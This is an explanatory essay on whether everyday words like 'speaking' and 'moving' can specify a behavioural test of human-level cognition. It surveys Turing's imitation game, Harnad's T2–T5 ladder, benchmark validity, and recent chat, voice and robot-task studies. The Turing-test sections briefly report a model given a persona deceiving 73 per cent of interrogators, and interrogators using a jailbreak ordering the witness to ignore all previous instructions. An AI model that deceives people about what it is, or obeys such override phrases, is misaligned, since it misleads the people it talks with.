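# Are capacities such as speaking and moving defined well enough to test for human-level cognition?

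## Behavioural tests of human-level cognition and what they have to specify

A behavioural test of human-level cognition is a way to find out, from a machine's behaviour alone, whether it can do what people can do with their minds. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about such tests since the middle of the twentieth century, and AI researchers now publish new ones by the hundred. Test designers often describe the target in everyday words, saying that the machine should speak, see, move or plan as a person does.

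### Turing's imitation game

The best-known test of this kind comes from *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, by the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950). Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game, because answering it from the common use of the words "machine" and "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. In the first version of the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before.

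The typing is meant to separate a person's intellectual capacities from the physical ones. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The interrogator may ask about almost anything but cannot demand a practical demonstration. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the witness declines, saying it could never write poetry), a chess problem, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds, the witness answers 105621, which is a hundred too low. Turing does not comment on the mistake, but it suits the game, because the witness has to give an answer that a person might give, not necessarily the right one.

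Turing held that doing well in the game was enough to show thinking but not necessary for it. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, points out that he declined to define thinking and accepted that an intelligent machine might play badly. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. Many later writers mistook these figures for rules of the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats them as adjustable settings that are given particular values in the prediction. Proudfoot notes that Turing set neither a duration nor a number of games for the test itself, and scholars still disagree about how to score the result.

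### Harnad's ladder

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad has argued since the late 1980s that Turing's idea extends well beyond typed conversation. He reads it as a test of indistinguishability, which a machine passes when judges cannot tell its behaviour from a person's. The test must also specify how much behaviour the judges get to see, and *Minds, Machines and Turing* (Harnad, 2001) arranges the options as a ladder.

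| Level | What the candidate has to match | What would still give it away |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | A fragment of human ability, such as playing chess | Almost any other task |
| T2 | Everything a person can do in written exchange | A task that needs eyes or hands |
| T3 | Everything a person can do, in words and with a body | A look inside |
| T4 | Internal functioning as well, down to the workings of the nervous system | The materials |
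| T5 | Physical make-up, to the last molecule | Nothing that an observer could detect |

The small t stands for "toy", and there is no T1, because a model of a fragment is not yet a candidate for a test of the whole. *The Annotation Game* (Harnad, 2008), a later commentary on Turing's paper, calls the bottom level t0. Each level from T2 upwards includes the one beneath it.

Harnad considers T3 the proper target of cognitive science, which he regards as a kind of reverse engineering because evolution has already built the system and scientists have to find out how it works by building something that can do the same. He sets t1 aside because there are far more ways to engineer a fragment of what people do, such as playing chess, than to engineer all of it.

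Harnad gives several reasons not to stop at T2. The simplest is that people can do more than correspond. A human pen-pal, unlike a machine with only email, can go outside and report whether the moon is visible. He also suspects that written ability draws on bodily ability, since words such as "blue" or "truffle" get their meaning from interaction with the things they name. A tester could also include a photograph in a letter and ask about it. Harnad allows that a candidate able to process the picture would not fail, but says it would then be a computer with sensors, and the test would no longer be purely verbal.

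Harnad also uses an argument from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined carrying out by hand every step of a program that exchanges letters faultlessly in Chinese. Searle would send all the right replies without understanding any of them, so, he argued, running the program cannot be what produces understanding. Harnad accepts this argument against a pure program at T2 but concedes that it is not a proof, because it is logically possible that another mind that does understand Chinese comes into being as Searle shuffles the symbols. The argument does not apply to a T3 robot, because cameras and limbs are not steps in a program that Searle could carry out himself.

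T4 and T5, by contrast, require too much. Some details of the brain must matter to having a mind and others must not, and Harnad sees no way to tell them apart except by their effect on what the candidate can do. He asks the reader to imagine learning that nine friends of forty years are all man-made. Three match people in behaviour only, three in internal function too, and three in every physical respect. He asks which of them could safely be stripped of their civil rights, and expects the answer "none". A reader who thinks only living tissue can support a mind may well answer differently, but that reader would be disagreeing about which friends have minds, since all nine can do the same things.

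Harnad sets a strict standard for T2 and T3. The candidate must have the full capacity for a lifetime, and no ordinary person may be able to detect from its conduct that it is a machine. He considers fooling 70 per cent of people on one occasion scientifically meaningless. Because the comparison is with everything that people can do, he holds that the tester needs no list of abilities. *Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024), a dialogue with the chatbot GPT-4, still defines T2 and T3 in this way.

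### Capacity and performance

Harnad's term for what the candidate has to match is "performance capacity", and the two words mean different things. A capacity is what a system can do under stated conditions, whether or not it is doing it now, while performance is what it does on a given occasion. A fluent Portuguese speaker who stays silent through a train journey has the capacity to speak Portuguese the whole way but doesn't use it. The philosopher Barbara Vetter observes in *Are Abilities Dispositions?* that refraining from an action presupposes the ability to perform it, so something that cannot speak, such as a suitcase, is silent without refraining from speech.

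A tester sees only performance and has to infer the capacity, and the inference can be wrong in either direction. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates this with two students, one who passes an exam by cheating and one who knows the material but fails from nerves. It argues that researchers who study language models worry almost entirely about cases like the cheating student. Models can also fail tests of abilities they have, as the nervous student does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that cannot give its answer in the required format on a false-belief test, which checks for an understanding that other people can be mistaken. The same model may still show the relevant ability in the probabilities it assigns to the possible endings of the story.

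The definition needs the words "under stated conditions" because a system's performance can depend heavily on the instructions it is given. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each participant chat for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time and then pick the human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had been told to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it 73 per cent of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real person. Without detailed instructions of this kind, the figure fell to 36 per cent, according to *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the published study. GPT-4.5 can therefore pass for a person when given the persona, but does so much less reliably without it. Bergen's interpretation is that such models can appear humanlike but may be worse at working out what that requires.

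### The four things a test must fix

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. A reasoning test has low construct validity if a machine can pass it by recalling answers from its training data.

The term "validity" comes from psychological testing, and AI research has been slow to adopt it. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to score language models. About 78 per cent of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53 per cent of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured its target. Turing's game also has a validity problem. GPT-4.5 won partly by making humanlike mistakes, and Bergen now thinks the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, which is not what Turing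 intended.

A human baseline is the group of people a tester compares a machine with, together with their scores. The tester needs a baseline to judge from a machine's score whether the machine has reached human level, and using a different baseline can change the verdict on the same score.

Any behavioural test must specify the situations in which the candidate acts, the responses that count as acceptable, the people with whom the tester compares it, and the pass mark. If one of these is left open, two testers can watch the same behaviour and report opposite results. Yet fewer than a third of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included a comparison with a human baseline.

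Jones and Bergen tested a narrow situation, in which strangers exchanged typed messages for five minutes, or fifteen in a replication. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), calls for a much broader suite of tasks that developers have not seen. The tasks should come in several formats, because the quirks of one format can push scores up or down. People and machines should also get the same instructions and tools. In practice, their conditions often differ. For example, people may get practice trials while a model gets none, as *Agentic Large Language Models* notes.

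Tests differ just as much in which responses they accept. Four fifths of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues relied at least partly on an exact match with a stored answer. The witness's answer of 105621 would fail under that rule but is acceptable in the imitation game.

Harnad wants the comparison to include only generic human capacities, those that almost everyone has, such as walking and running but not grandmaster chess. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because real-world tasks call for knowledge people usually gain at school. That requirement is sensible for many of the abilities they want to measure, but it would exclude people who left school at fourteen, who speak and move perfectly well. Results also depend on who the judges are. Undergraduates at UC San Diego were slightly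 better at identifying the machine than people recruited online, possibly because they could ask the other student about campus life.

Leaving the pass mark vague causes the most visible problems. Participants picked GPT-4.5 without its persona as the human 36 per cent of the time, so they were right 64 per cent of the time. Turing predicted that interrogators would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time, and a tester who uses his figure as the pass mark will report a success. A tester who requires the machine to be picked as often as chance would predict, 50 per cent of the time, will report a failure from the same games. Harnad would fail the model even with its persona, because he requires a lifetime of performance rather than a few minutes of conversation. Burnell and colleagues avoid a single mark by placing a system along the distribution of human scores, but they still have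 to say what a position means, and they interpret a score above the median quite differently from one at the 99th percentile.

If the pass mark is "no significant difference from chance", it should also specify the number of games, because it is easier to reach with fewer games. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Finnish version of the test in which judges ended 36 games with 17 correct identifications, 16 wrong ones and 3 undecided. The model met the preregistered criterion, and the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. With so few games, though, the result is also compatible with judges who would be right about two times in three over a longer run.

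All of these designers had to make their choices explicitly, and they chose differently. Everyday language seems to make such choices unnecessary, since nearly everyone would agree that people can speak and move, and that a machine with human-level abilities should be able to do both. Does the word "speaking" or "moving" specify the situations, the acceptable responses, the people or the pass mark?

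## Why the words "speaking" and "moving" do not settle what to test

The two words specify none of these things, and Harnad encountered this complaint early. Harnad (1986), in *Searle, Turing, Symbols, Categories*, defended a robotic version of Turing's test on Usenet, a network of public discussion groups, and invited readers to criticise it. One of them, Daniel Simon, asked whether "human performance" would cover what all human beings can do, what most can do, or what at least one can do. He also asked how anyone would decide which observable features of people to include, and suggested that if somebody could write such a description, the robot's builders would need it before they started.

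Harnad replied that we already know, "roughly speaking", what people can do. They recognise, manipulate, sort, identify and describe the objects around them, and they respond appropriately to descriptions. Simon said sarcastically that responding appropriately should be easy to formalise. He argued that the only way to define any item on the list was to ask an observer whether the robot had done what the observer would have done. Another participant, G. L. Sicherman, had earlier joked that a robotic test might require the robot to tie its shoelaces, drink coffee, look busy at a desk, go home to the spouse and kids and watch television. But his list is as fair an account of what a person does with a body as Harnad's, and a robot could do well on one list and badly on the other.

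Later in the discussion, Chris Lishka asked how anyone can test for mind and intelligence without knowing what they are. Harnad answered that researchers first test for a phenomenon, then explain it, and define it last. That is a reasonable answer about definitions, but it doesn't remove the difficulty with speaking and moving. A tester who puts off defining speech must still choose what to say to the machine, how long to listen and when to call the result a success. Those choices are part of a specification, which settles what a capacity term leaves open.

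### The objection step by step

Set out in order, the objection runs as follows.

1. A behavioural test gives a definite result only if the tester has fixed the situations, the acceptable responses, the people for comparison and the pass mark.
2. The words "speaking" and "moving" fix none of the four.
3. Testers who fill these gaps in different but reasonable ways can reach opposite verdicts on the same machine.
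4. Ordinary usage does not favour one way of filling the gaps. To choose well, a tester has to know which tasks belong to the capacity and which of them bear on human cognition.
5. Cognitive science has not yet worked that out.

Therefore nobody can yet test for human-level cognition just by asking whether a machine speaks and moves as people do.

Simon's question about all, most or one human being is a version of premise 2, and premise 4 develops his question about how to choose the features. Premise 5 is a claim about the state of a science. Someone could reject it because they believe the right specification is already available, and still accept that the everyday words do not supply it. Examples and test results can directly support only premise 3.

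### Four ways for a word to be too vague

People who call a word "too vague" can have four different faults in mind, and the faults do unequal damage to a test.

Philosophers usually call a word "vague" only if it has borderline cases. A one-year-old who says "ba" whenever she sees a ball is a borderline speaker, and a robot that shuffles two steps and grabs a rail is a borderline walker. More information about the child or the robot would not settle the matter. This is a minor problem for a tester, because her choice of cut-off affects only candidates near the line. She can publish the cut-off along with the scores, so that readers can apply a different one if they prefer.

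Generality is a different fault, because a word can cover many kinds of thing without being unclear about any of them. Crossing a room, threading a needle, chewing and catching a ball are all clearly cases of moving. But a tester can't tell from the word "moving" which of these to include in a test, or whether the candidate has to manage one, most or all of them. A coarse description is a capacity term that covers many different tasks without indicating which of them matter.

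In everyday life, a general word like "speaking" rarely causes problems, because human abilities usually occur together. An adult who reads a page aloud without difficulty can nearly always hold a conversation too. Engineers, however, can build a machine that reads aloud but cannot hold a conversation at all, so the word is too coarse to describe what machines can do.

An ambiguous word has two or more separate meanings. "Speaking" can mean producing words with the voice or using a language, and "moving" can mean going somewhere or shifting something else. A tester who overlooks this may test the wrong ability, but once she notices it, she can fix the problem with one sentence saying which meaning she intends.

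Context dependence arises because speakers take certain conditions for granted. A patient leaving the dentist with a numb jaw can't speak, in one sense, though he still knows English. A robot may walk well on a laboratory floor but fall on wet leaves, so its makers and buyers may honestly disagree about whether it can walk. Testers can state the conditions, but the list is long, and each addition multiplies the situations that a general word already covers. Generality and context dependence together cause most of the difficulty, because no single cut-off or definition removes them.

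### Two systems that can and cannot speak

The word "speaking" does not settle whether either of two hypothetical machines can speak. System A reads any text aloud clearly but cannot take turns in a conversation. System B converses, but its pronunciation is poor and listeners often mishear it.

| Specification of "can speak" | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Reads an unseen page aloud, and strangers write down at least 95 per cent of the words correctly | Pass | Fail |
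| Talks with a stranger for ten minutes without long gaps or cutting in; the stranger may ask for repeats | Fail | Pass |
| Utters sentences that a patient listener can make out in the end | Pass | Pass |
| Books a dentist's appointment by telephone on a poor line | Fail | Fail |

Each row is something a sensible person might mean. Many readers will feel that B is the real speaker and that A only reads aloud. They are then deciding that the specification should put conversation above clarity. They may be right if the aim is to study cognition, but a charity that records books for blind listeners would put clarity first.

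Even testers who agree on the tasks can disagree about how much each should count. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, defines a system's generality as its average performance over tasks drawn from a stated distribution, within stated limits on time, memory and other resources. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine about as broadly able as a person.) His definition makes the effect of the weighting easy to calculate.

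Suppose a test contains only reading tasks and conversations, and *w* is the share of reading tasks. A completes all the readings and none of the conversations, while B completes 40 per cent of the readings and 80 per cent of the conversations. A's average score is then *w*, and B's is 0.4*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*), or 0.8 − 0.4*w*. If four fifths of the tasks are readings, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.48. If one fifth are, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.72. With a pass mark of 0.5, changing the mix of tasks therefore changes which of the two passes.

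At *w* = 0.55, A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.58. Both machines now pass if the pass mark is 0.5 and fail if it is 0.6, though the machines have stayed the same throughout. Majumdar also proves more generally that an arbitrarily small shift in the mix of tasks can stop a system from qualifying as an AGI, if the shift brings in tasks on which its performance collapses.

The word "moving" does not settle what to test either. System C crosses a car park faster than most adults but cannot button a shirt. A courier firm would say that it moves very well, but a care home would say that it can't help residents dress in the morning. A woman who uses a wheelchair and dresses herself would fail a test of walking a kilometre, which C would pass, and pass a test of getting dressed, which C would fail. Both can get across a room somehow, but neither can put on a buttoned coat and walk upstairs.

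The comparison also raises the question of why a study of cognition would test movement. Students on Harnad's course discussed this in *2b. Harnad, S. (2008) The Annotation Game* (2023), a class discussion of his commentary on Turing. One observed that nobody credits a baseball launcher with thought, despite its physical abilities. Another added that nobody would call a person less able to think because of paralysis. Both remarks count against treating movement in general as evidence of cognition. Some movements may still be good evidence, such as finding another way to fasten a coat that has lost a button, but the word "moving" does not distinguish them from the rest.

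### Current results on conversation

Real systems show the same pattern as the invented ones. Full-duplex voice systems can listen while they talk, as people do, and researchers have had to decide what counts as doing this well. *Full-Duplex-Bench* (2025) divides this into four behaviours. A system should stay quiet when its partner pauses in mid-sentence, say an occasional "mm-hm" to show it is listening (a backchannel, in linguistics), take its turn when its partner has finished, and cope with interruptions. It can be good at one of these and poor at another. For example, a system that replies the instant it hears silence will take its turns promptly but will also interrupt whenever its partner pauses in mid-sentence.

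A later comparison tested six voice systems on recordings of real people who hesitated, restarted and corrected themselves. The systems had to complete tasks that required several steps with outside software. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime completed the most tasks at the first attempt, 60 per cent, and interrupted the least. Google's Gemini Live 3.1 replied fastest, after 4.25 seconds on average, but took its turn only 78 per cent of the time, the lowest rate of the six. The oldest design used one program to transcribe the speech, a text model to write a reply and a third program to read it out. It always took its turn, but needed 10.12 seconds to answer.

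So a tester who cares about completing the task would choose GPT-Realtime, one who cares about speed would choose Gemini, and one who needs every caller to get an answer would choose the chain of three programs. The delays are less serious than they look, since a human clerk who has to consult a computer also keeps callers waiting.

Pace matters too. In another test, an automated examiner led full-duplex systems through everyday tasks, corrections and safety questions at a fast and a slow pace. The systems often became confused when both sides talked at once, and they handled corrections badly. A tester who spoke only in complete, separate sentences would have missed both weaknesses.

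### Current results on household movement

For movement, the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) is a useful case because its organisers had to specify the tasks, the scoring and the time limit. It is a yearly contest in which programs control a simulated robot in simulated homes. The 2026 round had 100 tasks in seven homes. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes them as ranging from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. A program's score for an attempt is the fraction of the goal conditions it meets. The program has one and a half times as long as people took on average, in simulated time.

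Progress from one round to the next has been fast. The Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge* describes the winning entry of 2025, which completed 12.4 per cent of its attempts on the hidden test. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 runner-up completed 41.2 per cent, although the organisers had doubled the number of tasks and shortened the time limit, which had been twice the human average.

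How good a 2026 system looks still depends heavily on the pass mark. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports 1,000 attempts by one system, ten on the public version of each of 100 tasks. The system succeeded in 45.4 per cent of attempts. It succeeded at least once on 88 tasks, but its average score reached 0.8 on only 34. One success is enough to show that the robot can do a task at all, but someone deciding whether to leave it alone in a kitchen would use a stricter standard, which far fewer tasks would meet.

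The choice of tasks can also reverse a ranking. Larchenko and colleagues trained one program to control the robot on all 100 tasks, and it did poorly on some of them. For 14 of these, they handed control to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, which moved the robot using software tools. On those tasks, Astra averaged 0.639 and the trained program 0.108. The team had picked the 14 because Astra did better on them in the team's own trials, so the gap does not show that Astra is the better controller in general. A tester who happened to draw those tasks would get a very misleading idea of how the trained program compares.

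Speed complicates the comparison further. He and colleagues also cite a system built around GPT-6 Astra that completed 37 per cent of the tasks, with one attempt at each. Preparation and execution together took more than 400 minutes per task on average, while the people who demonstrated the tasks for the contest needed just under six minutes. The contest can accommodate such slow controllers because the simulator waits for them, whereas events in a real kitchen would continue. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) list of rule changes allows a controller up to 600 seconds per request for actions and a total of about 10.85 hours for the longest task.

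The organisers also had to decide what happens when a connection drops (three tries to reconnect, then a failure) and whether a team may repeat an attempt and submit the best result (it may not). These rules do not follow from the meaning of "move" or even of "tidy the kitchen".

Another difficulty is that the robot has two arms with grippers on a wheeled base, so every entry in the contest would fail a test of moving that included climbing stairs. The human standard is also unusual, because the organisers collected their 20,000 demonstrations from people who steered the same simulated robot by remote control, and they set the time limits from those recordings. A person using her own hands would presumably be much quicker. A program that matched the demonstrators would be as good as a person at operating this robot, which is a real achievement but isn't what most people would understand by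 moving as well as a human being.

### Which human beings?

The phrase "human-level" is as unclear as the words it is supposed to make precise, because humans differ widely in how they speak and move. A toddler speaks in two-word sentences and falls over several times a day, while an orator can keep an audience's attention for an hour. A deaf signer may not use her voice and yet tell jokes, argue about politics and teach a class in sign language. The toddler is ahead of the signer if speaking means using the voice, but if it means using a language, the signer is far ahead of the toddler and may be level with the orator.

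Even among adults learning a second language, the standard for speaking can vary with proficiency. *Reproducing Proficiency-Conditioned Dialogue Features with Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue Models* describes a voice model adapted to recorded interviews with language learners. Researchers trained versions for different levels of the Common European Framework, which runs from A for beginners to C for proficient speakers, and compared reaction times, frequency of response and fluency. The versions partly reproduced the learners' conversational habits. Such a model might closely match a beginner but fall well short of a fluent speaker, so whether it counted as "human-level" would depend on which speaker it was compared with.

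Harnad's critics raised this problem in 1986. Glenn Reid pointed out on Usenet that language barriers and brain damage would make many human beings fail the test. Michael Maxwell imagined an English-speaking judge using closed-circuit television to watch a robot and a person who knew no English, and asked what the robot would have to do to pass as human. Harnad saw no difficulty in principle with foreign speakers. In the AIList Digest (1986), an electronic newsletter, he set the standard at the abilities of an undistinguished person. He allowed for variants of the test for people with conditions such as paralysis or aphasia (loss of language through brain damage), but conceded that intuitions and the test's validity probably break down in those cases.

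Majumdar goes further and argues that "human" is an ill-defined class for comparison. People differ in their abilities, cultures, upbringing, education and access to tools. There is no agreed set of tasks for comparing them with a machine, no agreed way to combine their abilities into one level, and no fixed allowance of time and equipment. He adds that a representative sample would not solve everything, because human ability is uneven and suited to particular surroundings. People fail at large sums that any computer can do, and they succeed at everyday conversation partly because they have grown up with it. He concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and cannot define a theoretical property.

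The first part of this argument, that people vary, shows only that the tester must say which people she means and where among their scores the machine has to fall. Burnell and colleagues do this when they propose a sample of educated adults. People also vary in height, but "taller than the median Dutch woman" is well defined. Majumdar says that claims about AGI are undefined, rather than false, until somebody states the tasks, their distribution, the measure of performance and the resources.

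His point about uneven ability is harder to answer, because it applies even after the tester has chosen her sample. To set a single human level for speaking, someone must decide how much reading aloud, conversation, persuasion and clear pronunciation each count. Using an undistinguished person as the standard, as Harnad's test does, doesn't remove that decision, because two undistinguished people can differ as much as systems A and B do. One may mumble but converse well, while the other reads aloud well but struggles in conversation.

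### The reply from reasonable sharpenings

A defender of the everyday words can accept all of this and reply that it matters only in some cases. The reply uses the idea of a "sharpening" from the philosophy of vagueness, which is a way of making a word precise without changing its clear cases. "Tall" has many sharpenings, with cut-offs at slightly different heights, and a basketball player of 2.10 metres is tall on all of them. Similarly, a machine that passes on every reasonable sharpening of "can speak" can speak, and one that fails on all of them cannot. Testers would have to argue only about machines that pass on some sharpenings and fail on others.

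This reply works for clear cases. It explains why nobody needs a specification to know that a suitcase can't speak or that a newsreader can, and it shows that the everyday words aren't meaningless. But it helps less if many of the machines people want to test fall in between.

In the comparison with hesitant speakers, whether the six systems pass a test of speaking depends on what the tester counts. With a pass mark of 70 per cent, all six pass if she counts how often they took their turn, since the lowest rate was 78 per cent, but all six fail if she counts how often they finished the job at the first attempt, since the highest rate was 60 per cent. Both are reasonable things to want from a conversation partner, so none of the six passes or fails on every reasonable way of making "speaking" precise.

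For household movement, the number of tasks on which a lenient tester and a demanding one would disagree can be roughly estimated. The system that made 1,000 attempts never succeeded on 12 of the 100 tasks, and its average score reached 0.8 on 34. On at least 54 tasks, it succeeded at least once but averaged below 0.8, so the two testers would disagree about more than half of the list. This estimate varies only the pass mark, and disagreement would increase if it also accounted for wheels and legs, the slowness of the controller and the difference between a simulated home and a real one.

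The reply also depends on which sharpenings count as "reasonable". If every imaginable one counts, nobody can speak, because some will require Finnish verse. Excluding any sharpening that most adults would fail removes those that are too demanding, though a person with a stammer would still fail some of the rest, and few people would say that he can't speak. It doesn't settle whether an easier task, such as reading aloud, is a reasonable sharpening of "speaking" or only a neighbouring skill. System A falls in the middle if reading aloud counts, but is a clear failure if conversation is essential. To decide this, the defender has to say which tasks belong to the capacity, and the objection was that the word doesn't settle this.

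Ambiguity causes a separate problem. A fluent signer who never uses her voice fails to meet any precise definition of "speaking" in the vocal sense. That result is correct about her voice but is no evidence about her mind, so agreement among precise definitions is useful only after the tester has picked the right sense of the word.

The middle need not be permanent. On the 50 tasks that appeared in both rounds of the household contest, the average score of Larchenko and colleagues' trained program rose from 0.260 to 0.371 in a year, and other teams did considerably better across the full 100. Machines may eventually pass on every sharpening of "speaking" and "moving" that ordinary adults pass on, and the coarseness of the words would then not affect the verdict on those machines. Harnad's T3 candidate would be such a machine, and he thinks people could recognise it without any list of capacities.

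## The reply that a test of indistinguishability needs no list of capacities

Harnad avoids the difficulty by comparing the machine with people directly, without first describing what people do. A woman can recognise her sister's voice on the telephone after two words, and would notice an impostor, even though she could not list the features of pitch and timing she relies on. Harnad wants judges to use this kind of recognition on a machine. In *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick* (Harnad, 1992), he argues that nobody needs a definition of intelligence to see that people have it and that the machines of the time did not. He adds that once nobody can tell a machine from a person, there is no basis for saying that one has a mind and the other does not.

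An indistinguishability test specifies all four things that the everyday words leave open. The judges choose the situations and may probe anything. A response is acceptable if a person might have given it. The candidate is compared with people as they are, and passes only if nobody ever notices a difference. The tester need not decide whether reading aloud or conversation is more central to speaking, because the candidate has to manage both. System A, which reads fluently but cannot take turns, would fail because it cannot hold a conversation.

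Harnad later separated two criteria within this standard. The empirical criterion is that the candidate really has the total capacity, for a lifetime. The intuitive criterion is that real people cannot distinguish its capacity from that of other real people. He stresses that it must convince more than one person, because a human pen-pal can correspond with many people and a machine that convinced only one of them would be doing less than a human can. He had also refused partial credit in 1992, comparing partial success to a plane that can taxi but cannot fly.

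Harnad thinks the intuitive criterion may matter almost as much as the empirical one. People can't read minds, but they quickly notice when something about another person is off, and he expects them to catch details that researchers, with their coarser account of cognition, would miss. If he is right, the gaps in cognitive science support the reply, because a list drawn up today would leave out whatever researchers have not yet discovered, while a judge might react to it anyway. A judge, unlike a fixed set of questions, can also pursue an odd answer. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the published version of their chat experiment, Jones and Bergen (2026) give this flexibility as a reason to use Turing's test alongside benchmarks, whose answers a model may have memorised.

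Many of Jones and Bergen's interrogators explained their verdicts by a gut feeling, but verdicts were most often right when the interrogator cited something specific, such as how a witness dealt with questions or a gap in what the witness knew. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), statistical models predicted interrogators' choices from differences in linguistic features between human text and text by GPT-4 or GPT-5. So a judge without a written list still weighs some features and ignores others, and researchers can partly work out afterwards which ones.

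### How much a run of successes proves

The empirical criterion concerns a lifetime, but judges see only a sample of it. Suppose each trial has the same independent chance *p* of exposing the machine. The machine then passes all *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 per cent, it passes 300 trials with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. In general, the upper limit at this confidence level is roughly 3/*n*.

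A failure rate of 1 per cent is high for a lifelong test. Somebody who had thirty exchanges a day with the machine would see it fail about twice a week. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a lifetime, on average, testers would need about three lifetimes of exchanges without a failure. Testing many copies in parallel could make this feasible, but testing a thousand copies for a month each would not show how one machine treats a friend of forty years.

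The calculation also assumes that the trials are random draws from all the situations the machine might meet. If all 300 trials were chats about weekend plans, the limit of 1 per cent applies only to such chats. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an earlier game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. They identified their partner correctly in 68 per cent of games overall and in 60 per cent of games against a bot. With so many players the percentages are very precise, but they don't show what the players would have noticed in a longer chat.

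In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, Hayes and Ford argue that a test of indistinguishability has a basic design error. Psychology students learn early not to build an experiment around failing to detect something, because a sceptic can always ask what would have happened if the experimenter had looked harder. When a machine passes, either it is intelligent or the judge did not ask questions that would have exposed it. To rule out the second explanation, somebody has to know which questions those are.

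### What interrogators asked in the chat experiments

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. Interrogators gave a confidence level and a reason with each verdict. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes. Some models were given the persona of a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. The study included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent.

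The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

| AI witness | Undergraduates | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

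A model passed if interrogators were not significantly better than chance at finding the human. Two models were tested both with and without a persona. Without one, both passed when online workers were the judges and failed when undergraduates were. The instructions differed slightly between the groups, and each comparison rests on only 53 to 76 games. Still, the undergraduates did better with nearly every kind of question they asked, so the choice of judges probably explains much of the difference in results.

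GPT-4.5's 73 per cent also fits poorly with indistinguishability, because an onlooker who reversed every verdict would have identified the machine in 73 per cent of games. The interrogators were reacting to a real difference between the witnesses but mislabelling them. On Harnad's intuitive criterion, a rate this far above 50 per cent should count against the machine, though it is excellent evidence that the machine can deceive people.

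Interrogators could ask anything, but they most often made small talk, in 61 per cent of games. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour and experiences in 50 per cent, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as ordering the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few did so, and those who did may just have been better interrogators. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful.

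A pass in these games therefore shows that a system, once told what sort of person to be, can keep up a friendly written conversation with a stranger for a few minutes, in a suitable tone and with plausible gaps in its knowledge. It is weak evidence about reasoning, which interrogators seldom tested. It is no evidence about remembering a friend's troubles from one month to the next, learning a job, or doing anything with a voice or a body, though models may well have some of these abilities. A low score shows even less, since GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA and hardly anyone would conclude that the two are equally good at using language.

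Several 2026 studies ran the test under different conditions. Jones and Bergen ran 396 games with 205 new participants, and every game lasted a full 15 minutes. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. UC San Diego reports that models passed as human at this length too. The model in *Cultural Competence in Context* also passed, although the researchers had expected the Finnish language and setting to make imitation harder.

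Judges did better in some other settings. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people and AI systems talked in groups, and the human judges were right 72 per cent of the time. The AI systems were recognisable partly because their messages were more than three times as long as people's. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judged spoken dialogues and were right 73 per cent of the time, while nine AI judges averaged 45 per cent. The systems tested also differed, so the setting may not explain the whole gap, but a pass in typed chat does not carry over to speech.

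AI judges save time, but they may give up an attraction of a live test, which is that the judge can follow up a suspicious answer. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) presents language models with 557 pairs of finished conversations from Jones and Bergen's games and asks which witness was human. A judge that only reads transcripts depends entirely on the questions somebody else asked.

### Where T3 ends

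To pass T3, a robot has to do everything a person can do, so somebody has to say which features of a person count as doing something. Harnad includes facial expression, but not the shape of the face. He thinks blushing, heart rate and pupils that widen at the sight of someone attractive are arguably part of T3 as well. He also lists differences that would separate people from a T3 robot: a kick to the left side of the head can leave a person speechless while a kick to the right does not, brains give off electrical signals, and people bleed when cut.

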